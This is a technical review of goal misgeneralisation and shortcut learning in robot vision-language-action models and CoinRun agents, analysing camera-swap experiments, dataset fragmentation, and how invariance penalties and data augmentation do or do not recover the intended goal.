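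To measure this, Xing and colleagues use the shortcut degree, the average of scores that people give after watching a video of each trial. A trial scores 1 if the robot clearly attempts the task associated with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour is ambiguous (for instance, if the arm heads for a point midway between the objects), and 0 if it tries to follow the instruction, successfully or not.

The fine-tuned policy had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2. With ten trials for each of the two swapped pairings and no ambiguous trials, the robot would have gone for the wrong bag 12 times, completed the right task 4 times, and attempted it but failed 4 times.

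The robot could still locate and reach for a particular object, but it chose the wrong one, which fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. A robot that had only lost its skill would fumble with either bag. The shortcut degree separates these two kinds of failure, unlike the driving benchmark's "stuck" category. However, a score of 1 requires only an attempt at the wrong task, so the shortcut degree measures which task the robot attempts, not how well it performs.

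The same thing happens without deliberate pairing. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of the training data.

### Measuring diversity and fragmentation

Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that different laboratories recorded separately. Xing and colleagues analysed a selection of 27 of these sub-datasets. They converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers using pretrained vision networks, scaled the lists to length 1, and defined the diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ as

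$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\right]}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two randomly chosen episodes. Identical images give a score of 1. If a sub-dataset contains $k$ equally common scenes that look very different from one another, and the images of each scene are nearly identical, the score is about $k$. The setting $t$ determines how similar two images must be to count as alike. The disparity between sub-datasets uses the same formula, but takes each pair of images from two different sub-datasets.

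The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than collections of web images. Even DROID, which its creators designed to be varied, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The disparity between sub-datasets depended on $t$. Robot scenes are mostly indoor tabletops, so they look broadly alike, but images from different sub-datasets rarely match closely. Xing and colleagues use the term "fragmentation" for this combination of narrow sub-datasets and little overlap between them. The tasks are fragmented too, as only 165 of 182,158 occur in more than one sub-dataset.

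### How much the camera reveals about the task

To connect fragmentation with shortcuts, let $u$ be the factors that matter to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ the irrelevant ones, such as the camera angle. Suppose there are two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Either factor then reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration came from, which is one bit of information. The remaining uncertainty about each factor is its average entropy within the sub-datasets:

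$$H(u)=1+\frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2},\qquad H(v)=1+\frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2}$$

Here the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. Since $u$ and $v$ are independent within each sub-dataset, the only information they share is that one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

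In the two-camera experiment, each sub-dataset has one instruction and one camera, so $C=0$ and the result is 1. If each sub-dataset has two equally common instructions and two equally common camera angles, each entropy is 1 bit, $C=4$ and the result is 0.5. With eight of each, $C=12$ and the result is 0.25.

Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity weakens the spurious correlation. The formula supports a narrower conclusion, because the shared information is one bit in all three cases and only the total entropy grows. With eight instructions per sub-dataset, the camera still reveals which group of eight applies, but the policy must read the instruction to choose within that group. If only the camera angles vary more, $C$ also rises, but the camera still fully determines the instruction.

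Overlap between the sub-datasets can reduce the shared information. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on $\bar I$ that falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain the same values. The bound holds if the shared values are equally common in both, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the first instruction and the left camera each occur in 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. All the values overlap, so the bound is zero, but $\bar I$ is actually 0.32, and the camera predicts the instruction correctly in 82% of demonstrations.

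### The camera-swap test in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. In all ten tasks, the arm moves a bowl to a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts and how the instruction describes that place. The training data paired one set of starting positions with one range of camera angles and a second set with another range, and the test swapped the two ranges.

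The experiments compared π0, MiniVLA (a smaller VLA trained from scratch), and Diffusion Policy (which receives no instruction). Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut degree in all three. With the cameras swapped, each model went from no successes to at least some. The shortcut disappeared before the successes began, so at an intermediate stage the robot had stopped pursuing the wrong task but could not yet do the right one.

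More starting positions per sub-dataset also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it was given no instruction to rely on. Xing and colleagues chose camera angles around the point where each model's behaviour changed, so the curves show that this transition exists, but not how much diversity a typical dataset needs.

In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle, and MiniVLA's success under changed pairings fell to zero. The formula helps explain why. With five tasks at each of two angles, $C$ is 4.6 and the normalised mutual information is 0.46. With one angle per task, the angle identifies the task exactly and the normalised mutual information rises to 1. If each sub-dataset had instead used the same five angles for all five of its tasks, there would still have been ten angles, but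 the value would have fallen to 0.30.

Real datasets have the same problem. In one Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset from a Berkeley lab, the background changed over time as people moved around, and the tasks changed with it. In another, the lighting changed occasionally, but this did no harm because the changes were independent of the task.

### What the penalties would do

Xing and colleagues changed only the data and left training objectives and regularisation to future work. The following calculation is this report's own and applies the penalties' definitions to their two-camera data, treating each sub-dataset as an environment.

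Let $u$ be $+1$ when the instruction names the tissue bag and $-1$ when it names the snack bag, and let $v$ be $+1$ for the left camera and $-1$ for the right. The demonstrated action is $y=u$, meaning that the arm reaches for the bag that the instruction names. A linear policy outputs $f=\alpha u+\gamma v$. Since $u=v$ in every demonstration, its risk and its IRMv1 derivative are

$$R^e=(\alpha+\gamma-1)^2,\qquad \left.\frac{\partial R^e(wf)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}=2(\alpha+\gamma)(\alpha+\gamma-1)$$

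in both environments. Only the sum $\alpha+\gamma$ matters. A policy that uses the instruction alone ($\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0$) and one that uses the camera alone ($\alpha=0$, $\gamma=1$) both have zero loss, zero IRMv1 penalty and zero V-REx variance. When the cameras are swapped, $v=-u$, and the camera-only policy reaches for the wrong bag every time.

Even without the zero-loss problem, in which a perfect fit removes the penalty, no penalty based on the two policies' outputs could tell them apart. If the demonstrators made mistakes, the losses would no longer be zero, but the policies would still have identical outputs on every training example. More environments of the same kind would not help. Ten cameras with one task each would give ten environments and a single spurious feature. That is more environments than Rosenfeld and colleagues' count requires, but the camera would be perfectly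 reliable in all of them.

Ordinary training also ends at one of these policies, and which one depends on the scale of the inputs. Xing and colleagues derive that, when a linear model starts from zero, a factor has a larger initial gradient if the sub-datasets are farther apart in that factor. If the camera values in the example are $\pm2$ instead of $\pm1$, gradient descent ends with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.4$. The camera then contributes 0.8 of the output and the instruction 0.2, so the policy follows the camera when they disagree. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets have similarly worded instructions but different-looking images, which would favour the camera in the same way.

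The environment-classifier penalty reacts to these data, but unhelpfully. The camera and the instruction each identify the sub-dataset with certainty, so the classifier reaches its maximum uncertainty of 1 bit only if the representation loses both. The policy can then only guess which bag to pick up, which adds 1 bit to the cloning loss for that choice. With a penalty weight above 1, guessing therefore gives the lower total loss. Below that weight, the penalty is the same whether the representation keeps the instruction, the camera or both.

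### A third object seen by both cameras

Xing and colleagues fixed the problem by adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. They call this "bridge" data because it connects the two sub-datasets. As an alternative that needed no new recordings, they used an image-generation model to produce the other camera's view of every existing image.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
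|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Third object added, seen by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

None of the added recordings showed the snack bag from the left camera or the tissue bag from the right, so the new data never contradicted the camera rule for the two original tasks. The linear example explains how they could still help. Let the third object lie between the bags, with $u=0$ and $y=0$. The demonstrations then require

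$$\alpha+\gamma=1,\qquad \gamma=0,\qquad -\gamma=0$$

The first equation comes from the original data, and the other two come from the third object seen from the left and from the right. The only solution is $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0$, whatever the scale of the camera input. The action for the third object must be the same from both cameras, and in a linear policy switching cameras has the same effect for every instruction. Training therefore finds the right rule without a penalty.

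A neural network has more freedom and could learn to reach for the third object when the instruction names it and to follow the camera otherwise. This rule agrees with the intended one on all the training data, so an invariance penalty on the policy's outputs could not exclude it. The shortcut degree of 0 indicates that π0 did not learn this rule. π0 had to read the instruction for one object, which may have made it easier to learn to read it for all three.

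*APT* (2026), a paper on pretraining the part of a VLA that generates actions, proves that the best policy without instructions has a loss at most $H(\text{instruction}\mid\text{image})$ higher than the best policy with them. This term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is zero in the original two-camera data. The new data raises it to 0.92 bits if the three tasks are equally common and all three objects are always on the table, because each camera then shows one task two-thirds of the time and another one-third. If the third object appeared only in its own demonstrations, the image would still reveal the task.

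Many datasets are closer to the first case. *LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% when trained with instructions.

Synthetic views make the camera independent of the task, so the normalised mutual information between them should fall to 0. With the third object, it is about 0.52 if all three tasks are equally common. Yet the third object gave better results. Flaws in the generated images may explain this, but the difference is only four successes with 20 trials per model and could be chance.

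In another experiment, Xing and colleagues paired a banana and a watermelon with different cameras and backgrounds, then digitally swapped the fruit between the scenes. The swap reduced the shortcut degree on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. Like the synthetic views, this method requires someone to know which factors to separate.

### Penalising only the image

The environment-classifier penalty can remove information about the instruction only if the penalised representation contains it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* by applying a classifier penalty to the image features before the model combines them with language. The classifier predicts the task from the average of these features. Each task in their simulated test has its own camera angle, so predicting the task is the same as predicting the sub-dataset.

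The experiment used two LIBERO tasks with widely separated camera angles. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped trials in which the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong task's bowl position. The table gives average percentages over three training runs, without and with the penalty.

| Model | Success, swapped cameras | Shortcut rate | Success, original cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
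| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Without the penalty, SmolVLA and π0 both failed at least 90% of the time under swapped cameras. π0 went to the wrong place, while SmolVLA headed for the right place but usually failed to complete the task. Both learned from the same demonstrations, so when demonstrations allow several rules, the one a model learns depends partly on the model.

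The penalty eliminated the shortcut in MiniVLA and π0, but not reliably in π0.5, a successor to π0. One of the three π0.5 runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. π0.5 also lost 21 points under the original cameras. The penalty discourages any image features that predict the task, and these could include useful information about the bowl's position.

On a real robot, one SmolVLA variant's success rate rose from 0% to 100% when the misleading cues were the colour of a cup and a towel in the background. That result comes from a single training run for each condition.

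The penalty did not make the image features invariant, since classifiers trained afterwards could still recover the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the features kept changing during training, which made the task harder to learn from the image than from the instruction. If so, the method works by disrupting the learning of the shortcut, and low classifier accuracy during training does not prove that the features no longer contain information about the task.

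Gerigk and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each model using success and shortcut rates under swapped cameras, and the values ranged from 0.5 to 12. As with Coloured MNIST, the results therefore depend on access to the test conditions, and they acknowledge having no reliable way to choose the weight from the original pairings alone. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different method raised success from 0 to 0.58 on a similar camera-swap test.

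The penalty's effect depends on where the classifier is attached as well as what it predicts. *AdvDex* (2026), a system that learns from human and robot demonstrations, applies its classifier to a summary produced by the vision-language model, to make human hands, robot hands and grippers harder to tell apart. This summary can also contain information from the instruction, so if each type of hand had demonstrated different tasks, the penalty would discourage the policy from retaining the instruction, as it would in the two-camera data.

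## Vision-language-action models: invariance specified by the designer

Penalties that compare environments fail on the two-camera data because the camera angle predicts the task perfectly in both sub-datasets. A designer who already knows that the angle is irrelevant can instead transform the training images in ways that should not change the correct action, and penalise the model if its response changes. This approach needs no environment labels, but it relies on the designer's judgement of which transformations leave the correct action unchanged.

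The linear version of the two-camera example shows the difference. The instruction $u$ and the camera $v$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and always agree in training, and the policy outputs $f=\alpha u+\gamma v$. If a transformation swaps the camera, $v$ becomes $-v$ and the output changes by $2\gamma$. Adding the square of this change to the loss gives

$$(\alpha+\gamma-1)^2+4\lambda\gamma^2$$

For any positive $\lambda$, this is zero only at $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0$, which is the policy that follows the instruction. The penalty still applies when the policy fits its data perfectly, because it does not depend on the training error.

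### Pairs of clips in DILL

Kim and colleagues apply the idea to the representations inside a VLA. Their method, domain-invariant latent lookahead (DILL), first trains two encoders on short video clips from 157,661 simulated and real robot trajectories. The transformations change the viewpoint, the background, the lighting and colours, the camera's characteristics, or the image quality.

- The task encoder receives pairs that show the same clip with two different appearances.
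- The domain encoder receives pairs that show different clips with the same appearance.

Both encoders learn to match each clip with its partner among the other clips in a batch. For $B$ pairs with representations $z_i$ and $z_i^+$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau}}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. Suppose a batch contains two moments from one recording, each shown from the left and from the right. A representation that records only the camera angle matches both candidates equally well, so its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The same is true of a representation that records only which task is under way. If the representation identifies the moment, with a similarity of 1 to the partner and 0 to the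 other clip, the loss at $\tau=0.1$ is about 0.00005.

A further loss separates the two representations by joining them into one vector and pushing the distribution of these vectors towards a standard normal distribution, whose components are uncorrelated. If the vectors were jointly normal, this lack of correlation would make the task and domain parts independent. Kim and colleagues call this an approximation and do not claim a guarantee.

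The encoders then stay fixed while the VLA learns from demonstrations. One part of the policy produces the "lookahead", a prediction of the task encoder's representation of the next few frames. Another part summarises the current scene, and the separation loss discourages it from encoding the domain. The component that chooses actions receives only these two representations. Neither encoder runs when the robot is in use, and the method adds 0.3 milliseconds to each prediction.

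### What removed the camera shortcut

Kim and colleagues used the camera-swap test that Xing and colleagues devised in LIBERO. They trained policies on five tasks seen from the left and five seen from the right, then swapped the views for testing. Plain behaviour cloning never completed the commanded task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. DILL succeeded in 58% of trials and had a shortcut degree of 0.05.

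The comparison also includes versions that lack parts of the method. All except plain cloning used the augmented clips. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | Original views | Swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Cloning with augmented data | 82 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Lookahead to ordinary video features | 76 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DILL without separation of the present scene | 60 | 44 | 0.06 |
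| DILL without lookahead | 50 | 62 | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 58 | 0.05 |

Augmented data alone raised success under swapped views by only two points, so most of the improvement came from the losses. But the augmented clips came from other datasets, and the LIBERO demonstrations used afterwards still paired each task with one side, so plain cloning could learn the shortcut from them. The control therefore did not test transforming the demonstrations themselves. In Xing and colleagues' real-robot experiment, synthetic views of the original demonstrations removed most of the shortcut without a new loss.

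Predicting the future was not essential to reducing shortcut learning either, since the version without lookahead had the lowest shortcut degree. Lookahead mainly restored success under the original views, from 50% to 66%.

It is less clear why an invariant prediction target should remove the shortcut. The target contains no camera angle, but the policy can still use the angle to guess which task is under way and hence what the next frames will contain. In the linear example, the target is still $u$, and $v$ predicts it perfectly. The policy may have learned from the earlier clips, where viewpoint did not determine the task, to ignore viewpoint, and then continued to ignore it. The experiments do not test this.

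On a real robot arm, Kim and colleagues paired red targets with the left view and blue targets with the right. After they swapped the views, plain cloning succeeded 29.7% of the time and DILL 80.2%, and the shortcut degree fell from 0.47 to zero. A version of DILL that predicted the present task representation instead of the future one did about as well, at 83.3%.

### Robustness beyond the camera

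*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests VLAs under seven kinds of change to LIBERO. Kim and colleagues pretrained DILL on the transformed clips, then adapted it to the standard LIBERO demonstrations. They evaluated it on all seven changes without training it on any of the benchmark's altered images. Their best baseline was OpenVLA-OFT, which was limited, like DILL, to a single fixed camera.

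| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | Cloning with augmented data | DILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.3 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Camera moved | 10.4 | 39.3 | 68.4 |
| Lighting | 76.8 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Background | 93.6 | 50.5 | 70.0 |
| Sensor noise | 49.9 | 6.3 | 68.7 |
| Average of the four visual changes | 57.7 | 38.2 | 69.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 38.7 | – | 21.4 |
| Object layout | 69.9 | – | 55.1 |
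| Reworded instruction | 70.5 | – | 2.9 |

Comparing DILL with cloning on augmented data is the fairest test of the losses, because the two methods have nearly the same success on unperturbed tasks. Under visual changes, DILL scored 31 points higher on average. Its 11-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT depends on the camera test. On the lighting, background and noise tests alone, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 73.4% and DILL 69.4%.

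A second camera may be a simpler remedy. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 78.7% on the same four changes with a wrist camera added, compared with 57.2% without it. The camera perturbation moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist view is already invariant to it. More recent systems also score higher overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven changes, compared with 50.8% for DILL, although the two evaluations differ in training and inputs. ΔWAM scored only 60.9% when the camera moved.

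DILL may have replaced reliance on the camera with reliance on exact wording, since its success rate was only 2.9% with reworded instructions. The camera-swap test would not have revealed this because it used the familiar instructions, so a policy could pass by treating each sentence as a task label without understanding it. Kim and colleagues attribute the low success rate to poor language grounding, and list language templates among the correlations that their method does not address.

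OpenVLA-OFT's 70.5% is not good evidence that it understands its instructions either. When Fei and colleagues gave it blank instructions, its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks barely changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

### Ignoring the instruction at almost no cost

*APT*'s bound on the cost of ignoring the instruction explains why ordinary training tolerates this behaviour. Let $v$ now stand for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The lowest possible cloning loss is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ with the instruction and $H(a\mid v)$ without it, and the bound follows from writing the difference in two ways:

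$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

If the image nearly always reveals the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero, and so is the benefit of reading the instruction.

Ignoring the instruction can add little to a policy's average training loss and still make it perform the wrong task often. Suppose an episode has 200 frames and two equally likely instructions. The scene does not reveal the instruction in the first 10 frames, but the arm's position reveals it in the rest. The average uncertainty about the instruction is $10/200\times1=0.05$ bits per frame. Ignoring the instruction therefore adds at most 0.05 bits per frame to the training loss, but the policy can only guess which task to start.

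*APT* addresses this problem by training the action-generating part of the VLA in two stages. In the first, that part learns the range of movements that suit a scene from images and actions alone. The second stage adds the instruction and new layers to process it, and trains the whole policy.

In a simulated pick-and-place test, two-stage training raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unseen objects and from 66% to 92% with unseen containers, without changing the architecture. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that includes instructions naming a different object in a familiar scene, the method averaged 28% on those instructions, compared with 21% for LangForce, about 1% for π0.5 and 0% for π0. On a real robot with unseen objects, containers and surroundings, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 16.

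The bound does not explain these gains. *APT* argues that the remaining loss in the second stage encourages the model to use language, but this incentive is no larger than in ordinary training, because the bound is the same. The bound is zero in the two-camera data, where the first stage would learn the camera rule perfectly. The method probably needs data in which the same scene sometimes leads to different actions.

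### Making the image a less reliable guide

Gerigk and colleagues specify a channel instead of a list of transformations, penalising image features that reveal the task before they meet the instruction. To see where shortcuts enter, they recorded the model's internal representation $h$ just before it produces an action and compared it with two reference points. One, $c_{\text{task}}$, is the average representation for the commanded task, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, is the average for the task that the visual cue suggests. The "action margin" is

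$$m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|}$$

A positive margin means that the representation is closer to the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, the margin correlated with how often the robot took the shortcut (rank correlation 0.83). Designers could therefore use the margin to screen models without running a robot, but they would still need images in which the cue and the instruction indicate different tasks.

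Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action component's access to one input at a time, layer by layer. In all three models, images moved the representation towards the cue's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back in later layers, but in the models more prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or was in the wrong direction.

The penalty increased the influence of the instruction during training. It also worked with another cue in a second simulator, where a robot had to place a block on the left or right and the background colour predicted the side. With the backgrounds swapped, the penalty raised success from 5% to 86% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 62% for π0. It raised success from 0% to 39% for π0.5, but the robot still took the shortcut in 39% of trials, and success with the original backgrounds fell from 97% to 57%.

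A more direct penalty, on the action component's attention to the image, gave language more than 90% of the measured influence in every model tested. But π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials and succeeded in only 3%. A designer can therefore move an internal measure in the desired direction without changing the behaviour it was meant to represent.

Each experiment used only two tasks. With more tasks, the image may legitimately reveal a lot about the instruction, for example when a drawer is present only in tasks that involve opening it. Penalising image features that predict the instruction could then make it harder for the policy to locate the drawer.

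### When the transformed feature matters

Suppose a robot loads parts into a press, and a work light shows whether the press is running. The demonstrator loads a part when the light is off and waits when it is on. A designer who counts lighting as a harmless transformation would pair clips that differ only in whether the light is on, and train the policy to respond to both clips the same way.

Let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the state of the light, and let the correct action be $y=s$. A policy that outputs $f=\gamma s$ has the objective

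$$(\gamma-1)^2+4\lambda\gamma^2$$

which is lowest at $\gamma=1/(1+4\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$ the policy responds to the light with only a fifth of the correct strength, and a larger penalty weight weakens the response further. IRMv1 would leave the correct policy alone if the light had the same meaning in every factory, since its loss and penalty would both be zero. The two approaches thus make opposite mistakes: IRMv1 accepts the camera shortcut because it is constant, while the designer's penalty suppresses the work light because it is on the wrong list.

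DILL might make this mistake too. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the viewpoint, lighting or noise from the representation that determines the action. The classifiers averaged 25.4% accuracy, close to the 21.7% expected by chance, compared with 64.4% when trained on the representation from plain cloning. DILL's representation therefore kept little easily readable information about these factors, which helps if they are irrelevant but not if one of them shows that a machine is running. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the same visual factor can be spurious in one setting and necessary in another, but they did not test such a case. The invariance was not complete, since their robot could still tell red targets from blue ones even though the transformations included colour changes.

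LIBERO-Plus would not detect the problem because its lighting changes never alter the correct action. A policy that ignored the work light could score well on it and still load a running press.

Designers can handle features that matter to the task in several ways. *RoCoDA* (2024), which augments robot demonstrations, leaves out random colour changes when a task depends on colour. *ReShoot* (2026) changes the instruction along with the image, so a cube re-rendered in blue comes with a command to pick up the blue cube. The added data did not clearly help with the original command, where success was 70% without it and 50% with it, over 20 trials each. When colour was irrelevant, re-rendering raised success on new colours from 0% to 47.5%.

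*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learns several representations, each sensitive to a different transformation, instead of choosing a single set of invariances. A representation trained to ignore colour, for example, is poor at distinguishing red cars from yellow ones. Later tasks can use whichever representations they need. For imitation, this postpones the choice of invariances, since a policy with access to all the representations could pick up a shortcut from any one.

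The instruction could also guide the choice. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how relevant each part of an image is to the instruction and weakens the less relevant parts without deleting them. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall LIBERO-Plus score from 69.6% to 72.6%. But an instruction such as "load the press" does not mention the work light, so the method would have to learn the light's relevance from the demonstrations.

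## CoinRun: would a penalty select the intended goal?

In the robot experiments, people watched videos to judge which task an arm was attempting. This is easier to judge in a platform game, where the intended goal and the alternative can be in different places. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, so the reward takes the place of a demonstrator.

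During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random accessible place. The trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, running to the end had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then examined which rival goal the agent had learned. Their training method uses an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned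 to move right. A penalty on inferred rewards may therefore correct the estimate of what is valuable without correcting the policy trained on it.

The paper also gives a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% to one that had memorised a route and wandered when started elsewhere. The test needs a list of possible goals and requires too much computation in large environments.

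### How many moved coins are enough?

Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. They counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of their usual 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents reached the end without the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further.

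Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure with a different learning algorithm and tried another form of diversity, placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of every level. The agent then generalised to coins anywhere, although it had never seen one in the left or middle of a level, so the training data did not have to cover all the test conditions. The data did contain plenty of evidence against the wrong goal, because the coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length and about two-thirds of the training levels had it somewhere other than the very end.

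A small displacement was less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. A more basic difficulty with using diversity as a remedy, according to Shah and colleagues, is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind before deployment.

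### What a penalty would add

Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not test any. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, apply the definitions of the penalties to CoinRun. Here, the risk in an environment is the share of levels in which the agent fails to get the coin.

If the coin lies at the end of the level in every environment, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the end both have a risk of 0 everywhere. V-REx penalises neither, for the same reason that it could not detect equally reliable colours. Now suppose there are two environments, and the coin is moved in 10% of the levels in one of them. The end-seeking policy has risks of 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0025. A penalty weight of 100 adds 0.25 to the summed risk of 0.1, for an objective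 of 0.35. The coin-seeking policy still has an objective of 0.

Unlike the shape rule on Coloured MNIST, the intended policy in CoinRun already has the lower ordinary loss, so the penalty only widens the gap, from 0.1 to 0.35. This can still help, because training usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy, and a larger gap makes it more likely to favour the intended one.

How much the penalty helps depends on how the designer groups the levels. If a share $q$ of one environment's levels have moved coins, the ordinary loss term is $q$ and the penalty is $\beta q^2/4$, so the penalty shrinks faster than the loss as moved coins become rarer. With $\beta=100$, the penalty exceeds the ordinary term only when $q$ is above 4%. The table shows three ways to group 10,000 levels, 100 of which have moved coins.

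| Where the 100 levels are | Risks of the end-seeking policy | Sum of risks | Penalty at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over two equal environments | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| All in one of two equal environments | 0, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| In an environment of their own | 0, 1 | 1 | 25 |

The penalty is large only in the last row, where someone has already identified the levels that separate the two goals. That person could also train on those levels more often. Giving the two environments equal weight raises the ordinary loss from 0.02 to 1 without any penalty.

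The environments must also be equally hard. Suppose that in the first environment the coin is always at the end, but the obstacles kill any agent in 15% of levels. In the second, the obstacles kill any agent in 5% of levels, and the coin is somewhere else in 10% of levels.

| Policy | Risks | Sum of risks | Penalty at weight 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
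| Seeks the end | 0.15, 0.145 | 0.295 | 0.0006 | 0.296 |

The end-seeking policy now scores better on the objective. Its failures in the easy environment happen to match the unavoidable deaths in the hard one, so its risks in the two environments are nearly equal. Ordinary training would have ranked the two policies correctly.

An environment-classifier penalty would work against the intended goal more directly. If only the second environment contains moved coins, a moved coin reveals which environment the level came from, whereas the end wall looks the same in both. The penalty therefore discourages the representation from recording the coin's position. With 10% of the coins moved in one of two equal environments, that position carries only about 0.05 bits of information about the environment. It carries a full bit if one environment contains all the moved coins and no others, so the grouping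 that helps V-REx most is the most harmful with this penalty.

### Invariance in reinforcement learning

The closest experiments to a CoinRun test applied invariance methods to other reinforcement-learning tasks. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapts IRM's original constraint by looking for a representation of the observations on which a single policy earns the highest possible reward in every training environment. The method is based on a game in which each environment has its own policy and the policies take turns improving. It acts on the average of these policies and does not use the gradient penalty from IRMv1.

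In Sonar and colleagues' grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a green square in another room. The keys were red in one training environment, green in another, and a new colour, such as grey, in the test. In a second task, a simulated robot arm with a hook learned to open doors with low-friction hinges. Standard training tended to produce a policy that used the outside of the hook, while the invariant method found a more robust way of hooking the door. They report that the invariant method generalised significantly better than standard training on both tasks, and on a control problem with distracting observations.

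Neither task shows which goal an agent pursues. The grey key is unfamiliar, but the room contains nothing else the agent might pursue instead, so an agent that fails to recognise the key may just get stuck. A better test would include a red key that opened nothing. In the door task, the two policies were different ways of trying to open the door.

Sonar and colleagues did not train agents on CoinRun, but their constraint, if applied there, would not exclude the wrong goal even when one environment contains some moved coins. If a representation keeps the end wall and discards the coin, the best policy that can use it is to run to the end in both environments, as long as most coins lie there. Because the same policy is optimal in both, the constraint is satisfied. The representation's only disadvantage is a lower total reward, as it would be in ordinary training. IRMv1 could detect colour on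 Coloured MNIST because the best level of confidence differed between environments, but here the best action is the same in both.

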